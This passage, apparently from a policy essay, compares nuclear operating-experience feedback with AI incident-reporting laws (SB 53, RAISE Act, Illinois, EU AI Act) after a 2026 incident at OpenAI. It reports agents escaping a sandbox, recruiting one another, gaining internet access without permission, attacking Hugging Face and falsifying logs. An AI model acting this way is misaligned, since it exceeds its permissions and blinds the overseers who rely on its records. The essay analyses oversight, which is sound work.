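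OpenAI has started changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from unknown agents. It also found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test. A reduction of that size is valuable, but it would not be enough by itself when a company runs so many agents. If participation in the July attack had fallen a hundredfold, about seven agents would still have joined. The number might have been lower, since agents recruited one another, but a single capable agent could still do a lot of damage.

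The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports both views. OpenAI was willing to hold back a model that did not stay within its limits, but it had still produced such a model two months after the attack. The model's development may have been too far along for the new training to help, so the training changes will be easier to judge from later models. In August, OpenAI published graphs showing that agents probed the systems around them more often as the research model's training went on. The same graphs for a new model would show whether OpenAI has made its agents less inclined to break out, which a count of successful escapes cannot show.

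## Incident reporting in nuclear power and in AI, and the limits of the comparison

OpenAI chose to publish those graphs, and no American AI law then in force had clearly required it even to report the July attack. Nuclear operators have exchanged reports of failures and near misses for more than forty years so that plants can learn from events at other plants. Engineers call this operating experience feedback. It is an obvious model for AI companies, though Japan's decades of participation did not prevent the flooding of Fukushima Daiichi.

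### How nuclear plants learn from one another

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency set up the main international system in 1980, according to *Incident Reporting System (IRS)*, a page by GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation. France used it to send out its first account of the Blayais flood. Each country has a coordinator who selects the most relevant events and codes the main facts about them, as Vital (2020) explains in a Brazilian analysis of the reports. The IAEA's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, which uses the system's present name, lists thirty-three participating countries. Professionals at regulators, power companies, design firms and research institutes read the reports. The IAEA also holds regular meetings where the people responsible for each country's reports discuss them.

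The system receives few reports. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2012–2014* counts 258 in three years, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience* gives 246 for the next three years. That is a little over 80 a year worldwide, while American plants filed 138 reports with their own regulator in 2023. A short list is easier to read, but it depends on a coordinator recognising which events matter. Anyone who believed the official explanation of the Leningrad accident, that a tube had been badly made, would have had little reason to tell other countries about it.

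American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO collects event reports from its members, analyses them and sends out recommendations. About every two years, it also sends each plant a team of experienced staff, who check what the plant has done about earlier recommendations. INPO grades the plants and shows the companies' chief executives how they compare, but keeps the grades from the public.

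INPO therefore sends someone to look at the repair, which the international system does not do. But it can't shut a reactor down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, it circulates event reports confidentially among its members and sends teams from other companies to review members' plants. TEPCO was a member. Before 2011, however, the reviews concentrated on how well staff ran a plant, so a plant could do well even if it was built too low to be safe from flooding by the sea. WANO later extended the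 reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of plant design.

None of this led to repairs in Japan, because nobody there had to respond to the reports. Japanese specialists read about Blayais and Madras, and the 2006 study group worked out what a flood would do. But a company that decided a foreign event was irrelevant did not have to explain why, or show anyone what it had checked at its own plant. Guidance was available. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* notes that the agency issued a guide on reporting unusual events in 1989 and replaced it with a fuller one in 2006.

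### What AI companies have to report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, injury, catastrophe, or a model dangerously deceiving its developer | Close to California's rule | Close to California's rule | Serious harm and, under the code, serious security breaches |
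| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check of the repair | None | None in the reporting rule | None directly, but audits from 2028 | Not required, though the AI Office can investigate |
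| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A company must report an incident if such a risk leads to actual harm, or if someone is hurt because the company lost control of a model or because an outsider stole or altered it. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

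The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically and did far less than a billion dollars of damage. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that only the rule about deception could apply, and doubted that the attack met all its conditions. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's reporting law therefore mostly excludes precursor events. Under the same rule, nuclear operators would have had to report the Chernobyl disaster but not the rod measurements of 1983.

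Even a reportable incident would teach other companies little. The text of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, asks for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- "a short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

It does not require the company to state the cause of the incident or what it has repaired. The state may pass reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention sharing them with other AI companies, which could use them most. The public can't request the reports, and CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, notes that companies may have trade secrets blacked out even in the copies legislators see. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will write a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies'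 names. The summary can show that incidents are becoming more common, but an engineer needs the details to look for the same fault elsewhere.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company could mention a precursor event in this summary, but each company decides what its assessment covers.

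In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' earlier message board and takeover of an internal service, because both concerned OpenAI's own systems. Acting on those earlier events could have prevented the attack.

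New York's and Illinois's laws shorten the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version of New York's law adopts some of California's key definitions, so it may exclude many of the same events. Its reporting section, reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI, requires the same four facts. But New York's new office can write further rules and could use them to ask about causes.

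Shortening the reporting deadline has a limited effect because the time allowed usually starts when a company recognises an incident. In the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches, most of the delay came before recognition, so a 72-hour rule would have changed little. It would have mattered more in the case of the Australian Medicare portal, where OpenAI was slow to report the access even after learning of it. To shorten the longer delays before recognition, a law would have to require companies to examine their logs.

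Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit checks compliance, so a company could pass it with a repair that doesn't work. But each year's auditor can check whether the company made the changes recommended the year before. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with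 the cost of delaying a major model.

The European Union asks for the most information about causes. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to meet this duty, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and a request for root cause analysis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, so it can check a repair, but no rule requires it to do so after each incident. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a research model that a company never intended to release.

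### What may change

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

The agencies' report, released in November, recommends cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, licensing auditors and letting officials order an emergency shutdown. It also suggests the state could assign auditors to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, which can decide not to invite them back. Random Lengths News' *California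 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that outsiders would test models during training as well as after release.

The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate each emergency shutdown and then update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This requirement would not cover an incident that ended before the state learned of it, as the July attack did. No recommendation is binding until the legislature passes it.

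Congress could still override these laws, though no federal statute did so at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on incident reporting and audits. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her party takes control of the House in January, which improves the new version's chances.

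### Lessons that carry over from the reactors

Operators at Chernobyl knew about the 15-rod limit but not that the emergency shutdown depended on it. AI companies could leave their engineers in the same position if they share only rules, such as "keep test agents off shared servers". An engineer who doesn't know that agents used a shared service to recruit one another may think the rule is about tidiness and make an exception for a trusted project. A useful incident report would explain what the agents did, why the existing barrier failed and what other setups might fail in the same way.

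Someone other than the designer should also explain the event. Aleksandrov, the RBMK's scientific head, chaired the council that blamed Chernobyl's staff. OpenAI did better by inviting METR and Redwood to investigate, but it set the limits of their work. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail but not judge the company's. Lau and colleagues report that a new group of more than two dozen House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its contacts. That may help Congress react faster, but an investigation also needs technical staff and the legal power to demand records.

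TEPCO's request to the civil engineers shows why further study needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. A regulator could give a company 60 days to show that a suspected flaw is harmless, after which the company would have to restrict the model until it had an answer. The European code also sets a 60-day deadline, for a final report, but the 60 days start only once the company has resolved the incident. A company that never resolves it only has to file interim reports every four weeks, which TEPCO could have done for years.

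The lesson these laws neglect most is the need for proof that a problem has been fixed. The RBMK's designers announced a limit on withdrawing control rods, but nobody checked whether it had been added to the operating procedures. For an AI company, the best proof would be to recreate the conditions of the incident while outsiders watch and see whether the agents still escape. OpenAI ran attacks like this on its own defences before resuming training in October. An independent team could do the same and publish the result without revealing the weaknesses it found.

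### Where the comparison weakens

All RBMKs shared one basic design and were meant to run for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Frequent replacement makes repairs easier, because a company can put a change into its next model without rebuilding anything. But it also makes the lessons from incidents go out of date sooner. If a company releases a new model every four months, a yearly summary of incidents may describe models that are two or three generations old.

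An AI company's methods for training, testing and monitoring its models outlast any single model. Training that rewards a model for cheating is more like a flaw in the RBMK's design than a fault in one reactor, because every model trained that way may have the same flaw. Incident reports will therefore stay useful for longer if they describe the training and the test as well as the model.

Engineers could calculate roughly how an RBMK would behave, and the 1983 measurements had a clear physical cause. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's billions of internal numbers whether it will break out of a test. The comparison is therefore weakest at the second step, explaining the event. A company may stop one kind of misbehaviour without knowing why it happened, so it can't be sure the same cause won't produce another kind. Until companies can explain these events better, they have reason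 to take more precautions.

Unlike reactor engineers, who could not repeatedly blow up an RBMK to study how it failed, AI companies can repeat a test as often as they can afford. But ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If agents complete *n* independent runs without a break-out, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be nearly 3 in 1,000. A company running 100,000 agents a day could then have up to 300 break-outs daily, and it would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that it should expect fewer than one a day. Even that assumes the agents behave the same way when they recognise a test as when they don't.

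Software is also much easier to withdraw than a reactor. A company can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes, while closing every RBMK would have deprived the Soviet Union of a large share of its electricity. AI companies therefore have less excuse than TEPCO had for continuing to operate while they investigate. Withdrawing a model will become harder as hospitals and businesses come to depend on particular models, because a shutdown will then harm people too.

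Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or someone steals them, no recall will reach every copy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless models are already free for anyone to download and alter. Developers have to apply the nuclear lessons to these models before release, because there may be no way to fix them afterwards. California's proposed shutdown power would work well on a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but poorly on one that thousands of people have downloaded.

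Unlike the seawater at Fukushima Daiichi, the AI agents in OpenAI's sandbox kept trying new ways out, and some of them falsified parts of their logs. An estimate of how often a barrier fails by chance will therefore be too low for a barrier that agents are trying to get past. Investigators also need records that the agents can't alter.

The companies' incentives also differ. When INPO began, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so they lost little by telling one another about their failures. They also knew that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. AI companies share that concern, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a full account of a failed training method may help a rival. Voluntary sharing will probably work less well among AI companies than it did for INPO, which strengthens the case for a legal duty to report incidents.

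### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident that society will have time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world as people learned to use them. They argue that adoption lags behind what AI can do in a laboratory, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators have to be satisfied. People would need to see a system work well in minor tasks before they trusted it with important ones. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and they support incident reporting as a way to learn about risks.

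Nuclear power was a normal technology in this sense, and its history supports part of their argument. Institutions adapted. France reassessed all its plants after a flood in which no fuel melted, and INPO began inspections after an accident that released little radioactivity. Resilience also helped at Fukushima Daiichi, where one air-cooled generator saved two reactors.

The Soviet Union had more than ten years to make repairs after the Leningrad accident, and Japan had more than eleven after the Blayais flood, but time alone was not enough to get them made. Slow adoption did not help at Leningrad either. The accident happened at the first RBMK, when there was still time to change the others, and by 1986 the Soviet Union had about fifteen of them. Even France, which took its warning seriously, had not finished its flood works after twelve years. That pace may be fast enough for a technology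 that spreads over decades, but it is far too slow for AI, whose capabilities change in months.

The 2026 incidents are a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because they happened during training and testing. The main model in the July attack was a research model that no customer had adopted. Cautious buyers and professional rules slow AI's adoption in a hospital, but they had no influence over a test inside OpenAI, and the agents gained internet access without permission.

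Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that these were ordinary security failures. Their essay recommends familiar controls, such as giving a system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, and OpenAI had neglected some of them. They could add that the harm was limited and that existing institutions responded. California, for example, is suing OpenAI under its existing laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Since the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

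This is a good reply to the claim that the incidents proved AI uncontrollable. It is a weaker reason to expect that companies will control AI in time, because watertight doors were an ordinary measure too. A better test of their view would be a serious break-out at a company that already had the ordinary controls. The July attack doesn't qualify, because OpenAI had not used its monitoring software on those tests. The incident of 20 September comes closer, but OpenAI still had no automatic way to stop the run.
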